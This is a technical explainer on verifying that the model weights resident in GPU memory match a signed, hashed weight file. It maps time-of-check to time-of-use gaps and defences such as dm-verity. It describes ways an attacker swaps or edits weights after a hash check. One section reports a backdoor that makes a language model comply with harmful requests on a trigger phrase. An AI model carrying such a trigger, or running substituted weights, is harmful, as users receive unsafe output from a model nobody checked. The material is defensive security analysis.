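# Verified weight files and the weights a GPU actually computes with

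## From weight file to GPU memory: what a hash covers

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and the developer saves them in one or more weight files. To run the model, a server copies the weights into the memory of a GPU (graphics processing unit), the chip that does the arithmetic. The GPU then computes every answer from that copy. Good tools exist for checking that a weight file is the right one, but they don't check the copy in GPU memory.

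Suppose a company runs an open model. Its start-up script hashes the weight files, finds that the result matches the publisher's value and logs a success. Before the serving software reopens the files to load them, whoever controls the storage replaces them with a cheaper, compressed version of the model under the same file names. The log entry is accurate, but every answer the service gives comes from a model that nobody checked. The swap did not require breaking the hash. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, an interval between verifying data and using it during which the data can change.

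The values that the model's computation reads from GPU memory are the *resident weights*. The problem is to establish that they match the file.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or 140 GB. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest as the first. So anyone who has the right digest from a source they trust (the *reference value*) can hash their own copy and compare. If the *file digest*, the hash of the weight file's bytes as stored, equals the reference value, then the hashing program read the publisher's bytes. The match doesn't cover anything that happens after that read.

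A digital signature shows where the reference value came from. Only the holder of the publisher's private key can sign the digest, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Some publishers already sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its online catalog since March 2025. The signature covers a manifest, which lists the model's files with a hash for each, so a user checks the weights and configuration together. One signed listing, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is 131.43 GB, about the size of the example above. NVIDIA writes that signing lets users verify authenticity "at the point of use". That overstates what the tool checks, because it reads files in a directory, while the GPU computes with the weights in its own memory.

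A cloud server is usually a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software on a larger host machine. The host's operator can ordinarily read and change anything in the VM's memory. In a *confidential VM*, the processor protects that memory from the host and its operator. AMD and Intel sell processors that can do this, and NVIDIA's GPUs need one of them for their own confidential mode (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

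The host still builds the VM. It supplies the firmware, the operating system kernel and the kernel's start-up options. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* treats all of these as untrusted until someone has established their integrity. To make that check possible, the processor hashes the VM's initial contents at start-up and records the result, called the *launch measurement*. Tinfoil, a company that serves models from confidential VMs, describes a boot sequence in its *Attestation architecture* in which the processor measures the firmware first and then the kernel with its initial file system.

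Remote attestation gives a distant party the launch measurement and a reason to believe it. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, and the distant party checks the signature and the value. In *RFC 9334*, from the Internet standards body IETF, an attester produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. With an AI service, the relying party might be a customer deciding whether to send a confidential prompt. GPUs can also sign reports, which cover their firmware and configuration.

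The launch measurement covers what the VM contains when it starts. The weights usually arrive from disk afterwards, so the measurement by itself doesn't cover them. The design in Tinfoil (2026) starts from this limitation and has the processor also measure the expected hash of the weights and the code that enforces it. Without a check like this, VMs that start from the same image have the same launch measurement whichever weights they load.

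### Five places where the weights sit

The weights pass from storage through the page cache, process memory and a staging buffer into GPU memory before the GPU computes with them. Who can write to the copy changes at each stage.

Storage is a disk or a network volume that looks like one. Anyone with write access to the files can change them there, and so can the host's operator, even when the VM is confidential. Reshetova and Bilbao assume that a misbehaving host fully controls data in transit between the VM and any device the host manages, so it can alter the data or supply an out-of-date version. The host can therefore return one set of bytes to the hashing program and another to the loader, without having to time a file swap as in the example.

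When a program reads a file, Linux keeps the contents in spare memory, the *page cache*, and serves later reads from there. Inside a confidential VM the page cache lies in protected memory, so the host cannot write to it, though the VM's own kernel and privileged software can. The hashing pass fills this cache, which can solve the time-of-check problem if the loader then reads the same bytes from it. Large models often don't fit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode by researchers at IBM and Ohio State, used test VMs with 64 GB of memory each, which is less than half the size of a 140 GB model. By the time such a VM finishes hashing that model, the kernel has dropped most of the file from the cache, and the loader has to read those parts from the disk again.

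The serving software then loads the weights into its own process memory. It can copy them or use *memory mapping*, which makes the file's contents appear as memory and fetches each page only when the program accesses it. The choice affects which copy a check covers. On Linux, a private mapping stays file-backed, as *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) notes, so the process may have no separate copy, and a page the program hasn't accessed may still be on the disk. On macOS, the same paper found that a 60 GB private mapping became 58 GB of separate memory once Apple's graphics layer started using it. The serving process, the kernel and anyone with administrator rights inside the VM can modify the weights at this stage. The process often has good reason to, because loaders convert number formats and split tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) across several GPUs. After that, the bytes no longer match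 the file digest even when nothing is wrong.

A GPU cannot ordinarily read a confidential VM's protected memory, so the driver puts the data in a *staging buffer*, or bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the GPU can read. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that anyone on the system can access these pages, but the driver encrypts and authenticates the data, so a host that alters it causes an error. Their white paper also describes a direct path that skips the buffer, for newer GPUs paired with suitable processors. Outside confidential mode, data commonly passes through host memory too. *ElasticMoE* (2025), a paper about scaling models up and down quickly, describes loading from disk to an accelerator as typically staging tensors in host memory. On an ordinary server, the operator can write to that memory freely.

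The last stage is GPU memory, where the resident weights must be in plaintext because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the GPU can't otherwise process them. In confidential mode, the host can't read or write the *protected GPU memory* that holds them. But the software in the VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM effectively undermines the integrity of the GPU's protection too.

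### Three sources of difference

If the weights in GPU memory differ from the verified file, the cause is the operator or host outside the confidential VM, software inside the VM, or a hardware fault.

Storage is the easiest place for the outside party to alter the weights. Tinfoil says it doesn't rely on signed files alone because a malicious host can tamper with the disk after the signature check has passed. A host also has a financial motive to substitute a smaller or more compressed model, which costs less to run. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on testing hosted models, lists as one class of provider behavior a vendor that serves a different model but returns the requested model's name. Confidential computing limits what the host can do, but NVIDIA's white paper puts denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Without a confidential VM, the operator is an insider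 at all five stages.

The protections around the VM guard against threats from outside, so they don't stop malicious or compromised software inside it. Software inside the VM may also simply have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM could load some weights, and even code, from an unpinned or default revision even when the operator had pinned the deployment to one reviewed revision of a model. In that case, the hashes of the reviewed files would still have matched, but they would not have covered every file in use.

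A weight file can already be wrong at the source. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports such a case in Pythia-2.8B, part of a public suite of checkpoints (saved states of a model at successive points in training) that researchers use to study how models develop. In a widely mirrored revision, files with different labels held identical weights. Neither file sizes nor successful loading could have revealed the error. *Lagged Coupling* detected it by hashing every file and requiring a different digest for each training step. A file checked against a digest from the faulty mirror would have passed, so a digest check is reliable only if the reference digest comes from a reliable source.

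Quantization is probably the most ordinary reason the weights in GPU memory differ from the published file. It stores weights in fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 where the published file has 16, which saves memory but changes the values. *Ventor-QTest* distinguishes undisclosed quantization from substitution and notes that quantization can change a model's observable behavior without implying malicious intent. Intent makes no difference to a file check. If the loader quantizes the weights in process memory, the file on disk doesn't change, so its digest still matches.

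To catch ordinary bugs, some engineers check the weights after they are transferred. *Miles* is software for the later stages of training, in which a trainer sends updated weights to the engines that generate text. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an optional check, run once at the start of training, that compares each engine's weights with the trainer's. Miles fills the engine's tensors with random values before sending the first update. Otherwise, an engine that already held the right weights would pass the check even if the transfer had written nothing.

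*Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) goes further and checks how the GPU interprets what is in its memory. The paper stores different tiles of a weight matrix in different 4-bit formats, with a map recording each tile's format. A GPU program that decoded a tile in the wrong format would produce wrong values without raising an error. To rule this out, the team ran an identity matrix through every quantized layer, so that the output was the weight matrix as the hardware decoded it, and compared that with the stored matrix. All 181.9 billion elements on one GPU architecture and all 60.6 billion on another matched exactly. This is a strong result, though it depends on trustworthy software to run the comparison.

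Hardware faults can happen without anyone causing them. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a processor producing incorrect results without any hardware indication. Errors can also occur in memory, and attackers can cause them deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, certain rows of memory are read so rapidly that bits flip in the rows next to them. *GPUHammer* (2025), the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs, degraded models' accuracy by up to 80%.

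The standard defense is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, though three can go undetected. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked four NVIDIA workstation cards and found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips in the four memory banks they sampled on each. On one of the cards, they silently corrupted memory even with ECC on, and used this to gain administrator rights. The cards use GDDR6 memory, and the results may not carry over to data-center GPUs with other kinds of memory. The attacker also has to run programs on the same GPU. In NVIDIA's confidential modes each GPU belongs to a single VM, so the attack would have to come from software already inside that VM, which could probably find simpler ways to change the weights.

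### What a check before loading does catch

A file check is still well worth having, because a harmful change to a model can be very small. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered six tensors in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. These tensors control how the model uses a large built-in lookup table, and together they hold 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the total. When a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase, the altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests from one benchmark and 64.0% from another, compared with 0.9% and 0% without the phrase. It scored 84.0% on harmless factual questions, against 87.0% for the original, so a user trying it out would have had little reason for suspicion.

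The team's defense against this attack is a program it calls a pre-load verifier, which is unrelated to the verifier in remote attestation. The model's producer signs a manifest that ties an approved revision to the digest of every file in the checkpoint. Before loading, the program authenticates the manifest, recomputes each digest, and rejects the model if a file is missing, added or changed. In a test on the full-size model, it accepted the untouched signed checkpoint. After the attack, it rejected the checkpoint and flagged exactly the six altered tensors. A whole-file digest can show only that something in the file changed, so identifying the altered tensors requires a finer comparison. The team also hashed every tensor in the clean and attacked files separately, and the same six differed.

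The result holds for tampering between the publisher and the disk. Fogel and colleagues list what it does not cover: a model that was already malicious when its producer signed it, a compromise of the signing system or the build pipeline, and any modification after verification. The last exclusion includes everything from the page cache onward, and the disk too if the loader reads it a second time. This exclusion is broad for this model because its lookup table, which has about 51 billion parameters, can stay in the server's main memory while the model runs, with the GPU receiving entries as it needs them. The authors say an attacker could also tamper with the table there, but they did not try this.

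## Verifying the same bytes that get loaded

Fogel and colleagues' pre-load verifier reads and hashes every file, and the loader then reads the files again. Most checks on model files work this way. The digest is computed from the first read, but the GPU receives the bytes from the second. The check is therefore reliable only to the extent that there is reason to believe both reads returned the same data.

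### Two reads of one path

A loader that verifies a weight file typically takes these steps:

1. It opens the file by its path. The kernel looks up the name and gives the program a handle to whichever file the name points to at that moment.
2. It reads the file from start to end, feeding each piece to the hash function and then discarding it.
3. It compares the digest with the reference value and continues if they match.
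4. It passes the path, and none of the data, to a loading library.
5. The library opens the path. The kernel looks up the name again, and the library reads whatever file it now finds.

An attacker with write access to the directory can replace the file by renaming another one over it. The hashing program's handle still leads to the original, so the attacker can make the swap as soon as step 1 is over, without waiting for the hash to finish. The digest will still come out right, and step 5 will open the replacement. Some directory layouts make the swap very easy. In the download cache of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, the model's named files are only symbolic links to data files stored elsewhere, according to NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*. Redirecting a link takes a tiny write and leaves the genuine data file intact for anyone who audits it later.

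The attacker can also edit the file in place. Keeping the handle open doesn't prevent this, because the handle leads to the edited file. The attacker can change any byte that the hash function has already read, even while it is still hashing the rest. The edit can be tiny, as the attack by Fogel and colleagues showed.

The page cache adds a subtler problem. When a program inside a VM writes to a file, the kernel updates its cached copy, so later readers see the new bytes. But if the host edits the VM's virtual disk from outside, the VM's kernel doesn't detect the change, and a reader gets a mixture of old bytes from the cache and new bytes from the disk, depending on which pages the kernel has kept. A hash check can therefore pass after tampering if it reads good bytes left in the cache from an earlier use of the file. A loader that uses direct I/O, which bypasses the cache, will then fetch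 the altered version. The serving engine vLLM has a load format that uses direct I/O.

### What a memory mapping promises

The kernel reads the pages of a memory-mapped file only when the program accesses them. Mapping a 140 GB file is therefore almost instant, and the reading happens later, as the loader copies tensors to the GPU. If some weights stay in main memory and the model seldom uses them, the kernel might not read their pages until hours after the file was hashed.

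Loaders usually request a private mapping, which keeps the process's own changes from reaching the file or other processes. It doesn't guarantee a snapshot of the file. According to the Linux manual's *mmap(2)* page, a private mapping may or may not show edits that someone makes to the file after the program has mapped it. Lokier (2003) described the kernel's actual behavior on its developers' mailing list, in *Re: mmap(MAP_PRIVATE) question*. The process reads the page in the page cache, as with a shared mapping, until it writes to that page and gets its own copy. A loader that only reads the weights never triggers the copy, so another program's in-place edits to the file appear in the weights it reads.

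According to the Linux manual, some apparent fixes also fall short. Linux once had a flag that made attempts to write to a mapped file fail, but the kernel now ignores it because it was a source of denial-of-service attacks. Another flag asks the kernel to read the file in advance, but the mapping call succeeds even if the kernel can't do so, and the kernel can still drop the pages and read them again. Locking the pages in memory prevents a second read from the disk, but it takes enough RAM for everything locked and doesn't stop an in-place edit from inside the machine.

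A program can map the weight file once, hash the mapped memory and then copy from the same addresses to the GPU. On a machine with plenty of free memory, both steps usually read the same copy of the data in memory. If the model is larger than the machine's memory, the kernel drops pages after they are hashed, and the copy to the GPU rereads them from disk even though the addresses are the same.

### Default behavior of common loaders

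Most open models now come in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face contributed to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and the raw values follow. A program can therefore read one tensor without reading the rest, which helps large models load faster. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* reports that the format cut the load time of BLOOM, a large open model, on eight GPUs from 10 minutes to 45 seconds. The function that loads a file in Hugging Face's *Numpy API* uses memory mapping by default, with ordinary reads as an alternative.

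PyTorch's older format, by contrast, is loaded with *torch.load*, which by default copies the tensors from disk to CPU memory and then moves them to the device that will use them, according to PyTorch's *torch.load* page. Once the call returns, the tensors no longer depend on the file. If the caller turns on memory mapping, the tensors load only when something accesses them, and the mapping is private by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017). Files in this format carry a CRC32 checksum for each record, which protects against accidental corruption but not tampering, since anyone who edits a record can recompute its checksum.

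vLLM looks for safetensors files first and memory-maps them lazily. If the files sit on a network filesystem of the NFS type and fit within 90% of available RAM, it first reads them into the page cache. An "eager" option reads each whole file into CPU memory before loading. When there are no safetensors files, vLLM falls back to PyTorch's format, so a script that hashes only the safetensors files leaves an opening. An attacker could delete them after the check and leave a PyTorch file for vLLM to find.

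Two other details in the vLLM configuration could mislead an auditor. The class that controls loading has a `compute_hash` method, but it is for hashing settings that affect the structure of the computation, not the weights, and the list it hashes is empty. The class has no field of its own for an expected weight digest. In one load format, a restarting engine gets its weights, already quantized, from a separate process that shares them through GPU memory. The engine doesn't read the weight file, so hashing the file at restart doesn't verify the weights it loads.

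### How long the gap lasts

The length of the gap depends on how fast the machine can hash and load. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a paper from Intel Labs, give two estimates for hashing on a CPU that don't agree. They put SHA-256 over 100 GB at "several minutes", but also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB each. The second estimate works out to 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. At three minutes per 100 GB, the 10,000 models would take 250 hours.

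Neither estimate comes with a measurement. The faster one is roughly the speed of a single core on a recent server processor with built-in SHA instructions. The slower one would be reasonable if the disk, rather than the hash function, limited the speed.

Suppose a program hashes a file of size S from start to end at speed h, and a loader immediately reads it again in the same order at speed l. The byte at position x then waits between its check and its use for

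(S − x)/h + x/l

The delay between hashing a byte and loading it is S/h for the first byte, the full duration of the hash, and S/l for the last byte, the full duration of the load. For a 140 GB model at the faster hashing estimate, the delay for the first byte is 50 to 100 seconds, however fast the loader is.

The wait for the last byte varies much more. The fastsafetensors loader reached 26.4 GB per second reading Llama-70B onto four GPUs. At that speed, the last byte of a 140 GB model would wait about 5 seconds. NVIDIA measured a default vLLM load of Kimi-K2.7-Code, a 554 GiB model, from shared network storage, and it took 76 minutes. At that effective rate of 124 MB per second, the 140 GB model would take 19 minutes. NVIDIA cut the 76 minutes to about 5 by spreading the files over more storage targets and switching to a loader that makes many large reads at once.

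Even 5 minutes would be ample time for anyone able to replace the files. NVIDIA recommends a SHA-256 sweep after rewriting the files for the new storage layout and before reloading the model. Hugging Face's cache names large files by their digests, so the sweep checks each data file's digest against its name. This is a good test for damage during the rewrite, which is why NVIDIA recommends it, but it doesn't protect against tampering, since someone with write access could add an altered file under its own correct digest and point the link to it.

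### The Intel Labs paper

Spoczynski and Melara describe a time-of-check to time-of-use gap: an attacker with access to GPU memory or to the connection between the processors could alter the model after the CPU has verified it and before the GPU starts computing. They propose moving the hashing to the GPU, so that the check and the computation use the same hardware. They also expect this to be much faster, since GPU memory delivers 1 TB per second or more, compared with about 100 GB per second for CPU memory.

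A GPU is fast because it does thousands of things at once, but SHA-256 has to process a file sequentially, since the result of each 64-byte block feeds into the next. Spoczynski and Melara get around this partly by hashing many models in parallel. For one large model they use a Merkle tree. Their program splits the file into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel, then hashes the resulting digests together until one value, the root, remains. The root depends on every byte, but it isn't the file's SHA-256 digest, and it changes with the chunk size. A verifier who has only the publisher's ordinary file digest therefore can't use it to check the root.

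The loader printed in the paper doesn't follow the design. Its PyTorch method reads the whole file into CPU memory and passes that copy to the GPU, which returns a SHA-384 digest. The method then discards the copy and calls `torch.load` on the original path, with CPU memory as the destination. This is the second open from step 5, so the loaded bytes can still differ from the hashed ones, and the weights must still be copied to the GPU afterward. The paper's threat model treats storage and the hypervisor (the host software that runs the VMs) as untrusted. Either one could give the hash function a genuine file and `torch.load` an altered one.

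The fix would be short. By the time the hash finishes, the program already holds a full copy of the file in memory, and `torch.load` could read from that copy.

The printed method also sets its "integrity verified" flag to true without comparing the digest with any reference value. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies signers' keys. Spoczynski and Melara present the listing as the main methods only, so the full program may do more, but an engineer who copied the listing would get a loader that accepts any readable file.

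The companion code for training has a similar gap when it saves a checkpoint. It writes the checkpoint to disk, reads the file back, and hashes and signs what it read. If someone alters the file between the write and the read, the code signs the altered version with the trainer's key. This is arguably worse than a gap at loading, because the altered file will pass every later check against that signature.

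For models too large for GPU memory, the paper gives a separate streaming algorithm. It loads a chunk into GPU memory, hashes it, keeps the digest and frees the chunk before loading the next. When the root hash matches, the model isn't in GPU memory, so it has to be loaded again from a source that the check did not cover.

Spoczynski and Melara are more careful about hardware. Their capabilities table marks GPU hashing and PyTorch integration as available now, but lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only under TDX Connect. TDX Connect, which was still forthcoming at the time, extends Intel's confidential VM technology, TDX, with a secure channel between a VM and a device. Without that channel or something like it, the GPU returns its digest to ordinary software, and whoever controls the software can report any digest they like. The diagram that labels the new design free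 of the gap therefore describes future hardware combined with a loader that the paper doesn't show.

The paper gives little support for its performance claims. Its "Performance Results" section has no text, and it reports no measured hashing speed anywhere. It claims a latency below one millisecond per gigabyte, which is impossible for data that starts in CPU memory. By the paper's own figure, the link between CPU and GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds before any hashing. The claim that 100 GB takes seconds instead of minutes is at least physically possible, since the transfer alone would take about 3 seconds.

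The public code doesn't resolve the question either. The paper gives commands for verifying a model on the GPU and for repeating a check every 30 seconds while the model runs. It presents them as part of Atlas, Intel Labs' tool for recording a model's history, but the *Atlas CLI User Guide* for version 0.3.0 lists neither command and no GPU option. The guide does list an option for TDX attestation, which covers the VM and not the GPU.

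The paper's central idea of hashing the weights where the model will use them is still sound. Sentry, an earlier system that the paper cites, also hashes models on the GPU.

### Closing the gap, and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to open the file only once. `torch.load` accepts an open file as well as a path, so a program can hash the file, return to the start and load it through the same handle. This adds no overhead and prevents a rename or redirected link from swapping the file between hashing and loading, but it does not protect against in-place edits or a disk that returns different bytes on the second read.

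A stronger method is to load from a private copy. The program reads the file into its own memory, hashes that memory and builds the tensors from it. Because it reads each byte from disk only once, the hash covers the same bytes that the tensors are built from. Both common formats allow this. PyTorch can load from a buffer in memory, and Hugging Face provides a function that takes the contents of a safetensors file as bytes. PyTorch's example turns off the setting that restricts what a file can execute while loading, and includes a warning that this can be unsafe. A verified loader should keep the restriction on.

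The private copy uses extra memory, but a loader can limit the amount by verifying and releasing one file at a time. The Kimi model in NVIDIA's measurements came in 87 files totaling 555 GiB, or about 6.4 GiB each on average, so such a loader would need only about that much extra memory, with enough room for the largest file. On slow storage it would also be faster than a separate hashing pass, because it would read the files once instead of twice. vLLM's eager option already reads whole files into CPU memory, so hashing them there would take some time but hardly any more memory.

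Verification is harder when a model runs on several GPUs. Each GPU usually has its own process, which reads only the tensors it needs, but a file digest can only verify the whole file. Every process can read and hash everything, or one process can verify the data and share its memory with the others. Alternatively, a trusted process can compute a digest for each tensor once, from a verified file, so that each loader checks only the tensors it reads.

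A program can also hash the weights while streaming them to the GPU. It reads each chunk into a private buffer, adds it to the running hash and sends that same buffer to the GPU. Before allowing any computation, it compares the final digest with the expected one, and if they differ, it wipes the GPU's copy and stops. This needs memory for only a few chunks, and the transfer doesn't have to wait for a complete hash. However, the program acts on data it hasn't yet verified, starting with the safetensors header, so the code that parses the header has to withstand hostile input. PyTorch's older format is poorly suited to this method, because its files can run code during loading if the loader doesn't restrict them.

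The main drawback of streaming is slower loading. One core hashing at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second would slow the 26.4 GB per second loader by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. With a separate digest for each file, 10 to 20 cores could hash in parallel and keep up. However, that loader reached its top speed with GPUDirect Storage, which moves data from the drive to the GPU without passing it through CPU memory, so in that arrangement only the GPU can hash the data.

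The remaining approach is to stop anyone from writing to the file. Read-only permissions don't guarantee this, because a program that opened the file for writing before the permissions changed can still write to it. Administrators can also reverse the permissions or remount a read-only volume as writable. Linux offers stricter protection through files held in memory, which a program can seal against further writes. According to the Linux manual, nobody can remove the seal, and the kernel refuses any memory mapping that would allow writes to the file. A program can copy the weights into such a file, seal it, hash it and give the loader a path to it. This suits loaders that accept only paths, but the sealed file takes as much memory as a private copy.

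A host that controls the disk can change its contents even if settings inside the VM make it read-only. To defend against such a host, the VM must either keep the verified bytes in protected memory or verify every block as the kernel reads it.

### The case for accepting a small gap

inferd is an open-source background service that runs language models locally, using the library behind the popular llama.cpp program. A user can give it an expected SHA-256 digest. Version 0.2.2 hashes the model file in 1 MiB pieces and then passes the same path to the library, which memory-maps the file.

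The developers explain in the source code why they accept this gap. They say the interval between the hash and the mapping lasts microseconds. They also argue that hashing is no defense against someone with write access to the model, who has "already won, hash or no hash". Earlier versions instead copied the model into a private temporary directory and hashed the copy, which required space for a second copy. On Linux running inside Windows, the temporary directory was held in memory and limited by default to half the allocated RAM, so Gemma models of several gigabytes did not fit and the service failed to start.

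The disk space argument is fair, but the estimate of microseconds is too short because it starts when the hash ends. An attacker can rename a new file into place at any time after the hash begins, and an 8 GB model takes 3 to 6 seconds to hash at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. The model may still be exposed after the file is mapped. inferd can leave all the layers on the CPU, which then computes from the mapped pages, so an in-place edit could still change the model while it is running.

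The argument that the attacker has already won is mostly right on a personal computer, because a program that can overwrite a user's model can usually also change inferd's settings, including the expected digest. On such a machine, the hash mainly catches damaged or mistaken downloads, and the gap between verifying the file and loading it hardly matters for that.

An attacker who controls only the storage, such as the operator of a network volume or of the host beneath a confidential VM, can rewrite the model file but can't reach the service, its settings or the VM's memory. If the service reads the file once to verify it and again to load it, this attacker can return the original bytes for the first read and altered bytes for the second, without needing precise timing. Checking the bytes actually loaded would stop the substitution.

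With a small model, the page cache would probably prevent this by accident, because the second read would be served from memory instead of the disk. The loading code doesn't check whether the file is small enough to stay cached.

Reviewers should not rely on the comments in inferd's tests either. One still describes the private copy and says the timing window is "closed by construction". The tests cover a wrong digest and a missing digest, but none of them changes the file between the hash and the load.

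The abandoned design would have stopped a hostile host only if the temporary directory was in the VM's protected memory, because the host could tamper with a copy on disk as easily as with the original. The setup that held the directory in memory would therefore have protected against the host, but it ran out of space.

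## Checking every disk read against an attested hash

The Linux kernel component dm-verity checks each disk block against a stored hash before passing it to the program reading it. According to Tinfoil, Android phones have protected their system software this way since 2013. To use dm-verity for model weights in a confidential VM, a provider also has to show a remote party which hash the kernel checks against. Modelwrap, which Tinfoil introduced in February 2026, does this by tying the hash to the launch measurement.

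### Building the hash tree

Modelwrap starts from a specific commit, or fixed revision, of a model on Hugging Face. It downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard directory layout. It then packs them into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over the image. Spoczynski and Melara proposed the same kind of structure for hashing on GPUs.

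The tree starts with blocks of 4,096 bytes. dm-verity takes the SHA-256 digest of each one, and since a digest is 32 bytes long, 128 of them fit into one 4,096-byte hash block. It hashes those blocks in turn, packs the new digests 128 to a block, and repeats until a single block remains. The digest of that last block is the root hash. For 140 GB of weights the counts are:

| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks |
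| --- | --- |
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.79% of the model, which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. Nearly all of this is the first level, so the percentage hardly changes with the size of the model. Four levels are enough for anything up to about 1.1 TB. (Tinfoil's introductory explanation has the tree hashing pairs of digests, though the same post later gives the correct figure of 128. A tree of pairs would need 26 levels and about 2.2 GB.)

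Building the image and tree took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2. At the rates of the two larger models, 140 GB would take a little over three minutes. The provider does this once per model version.

Anyone can repeat the build and compare root hashes if the same files always produce the same image. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that the root hash depends on only two inputs, the Hugging Face revision and a numbered specification of the file layout and packing tools. Tinfoil also runs the packing tools in a container fixed by its digest, because a different version could arrange the same files differently and change the root hash.

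### Tying the root hash to the launch measurement

The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that the root hash must be trusted, as "there is no other authenticity beyond this point". Anyone who can choose the root hash can choose the weights, since they can build a valid hash tree over any data. The host supplies everything the VM boots from, so any change it makes to the root hash must be detectable.

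Tinfoil's original design puts the root hash on the kernel command line, the start-up options that the kernel receives when it boots. The launch measurement covers the command line. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a newer design in which the command line contains the SHA-256 digest of a configuration file, and that file contains the root hash. During boot, a measured program checks the configuration file on disk against the digest, then opens the weight volume with the root hash from the file. If anyone changes one bit of the weights and rebuilds the tree, the root hash, the file's digest, the command line and the launch measurement all change.

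The chain breaks if the measurement leaves out the command line. According to *SNPGuard* (2024), the launch measurement on AMD processors normally covers only the VM's firmware, so the operator has to extend it to later stages of the boot. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD* gives a setting in QEMU, a common program for running VMs, that adds the kernel, its initial file system and the command line to the measurement. The operator can turn this setting off. A verifier whose reference value includes these additions would then see a mismatch, but one whose reference value covers only the firmware would learn nothing about the weights.

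Cocoon, a system that runs in Intel's confidential VMs, protects its root file system with dm-verity and passes the root hash on the command line, as Tinfoil first did. According to Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images*, the hash of the command line goes into a *runtime measurement register*, a protected register that software can only extend with new hashes and that appears in later attestations, so a verifier who checked only Intel's launch measurement would not be checking the command line.

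The volume has a header between the weights and the hash tree. The header describes the tree, and the host can write anything there. Version 0.2.1 of Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) ignores this header. The VM uses fixed values for the hash algorithm and block sizes and derives the rest from the attested configuration.

### What happens when the loader reads a block

When vLLM reads part of a weight file, the kernel fetches the block from the disk, hashes its copy in the VM's protected memory and checks the result up the hash tree to the root. If every hash matches, the kernel returns the data to vLLM, and otherwise it returns an input/output error. vLLM needs no changes. The host can still make a load fail, but it can't make one succeed with different bytes.

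Checking every read closes most of the gaps left by hashing a whole file in advance. A 140 GB model doesn't have to fit in memory, because the kernel verifies a dropped page again when it rereads it from the disk. Tinfoil's example configuration gives a VM 64 GiB of memory, about 69 GB, for a model image of 62.6 GB, so some rereading is likely. dm-verity works at the disk level, so it also covers loaders that bypass the page cache. When a model is split across several GPUs, the kernel verifies only the blocks each process reads. It also checks the block containing a safetensors header before the loader parses it, which reduces the risk from hostile input.

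This protection depends on dm-verity's settings. The kernel documentation lists one option that logs corrupted blocks but still returns them, and another that verifies each data block only the first time the kernel reads it, to save processor time on weak machines. In a VM with less memory than the model, the second option would again let the host return different bytes on a second read undetected. Someone assessing a deployment therefore has to check which options it uses to open the volume, as well as the root hash.

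Verification slows loading. Tinfoil read all of a model's files from fast local drives with nothing in the page cache, so the kernel had to verify every block, and the read took about 80% longer than without dm-verity. At that rate, a 30-second load would take 54 seconds. The slowdown should be much smaller on slow network storage, because one processor core can hash data many times faster than the 124 MB per second of NVIDIA's slow vLLM load.

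The penalty may shrink. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity*, changed the kernel to hash data blocks in pairs on processors that support it, which raised throughput by roughly 35%, but cautioned that the figure "jumps around a lot". Tinfoil plans to use the improvement, which is part of Linux 6.19. If the full gain carried over to its machines, the penalty would fall from 80% to about 33%. Dm-verity doesn't slow down answering requests, because it plays no part once the weights are in GPU memory.

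### What a verifier can infer

With Tinfoil's design, a client who connects directly to a model's VM can reason as follows:

1. The signature on the attestation report is valid, so a genuine processor produced the report.
2. The report contains the public key that the server is using for the encrypted connection, so the client is connected to the VM that the report describes.
3. The launch measurement equals the reference value, so the VM started with the expected firmware, kernel and command line.
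4. The command line contains the digest of the configuration file, and the boot program checks the file against it.
5. The configuration file contains the root hash, and the kernel returns only blocks that match it.
6. The same file fixes the container holding vLLM by its digest, and the start-up command in the file points vLLM to the verified volume.
7. Packing the published model again gives the same root hash.

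So the bytes that vLLM reads from that volume are the published weights. The reference value comes from a public append-only log, where Tinfoil's release process records the expected measurement of each version.

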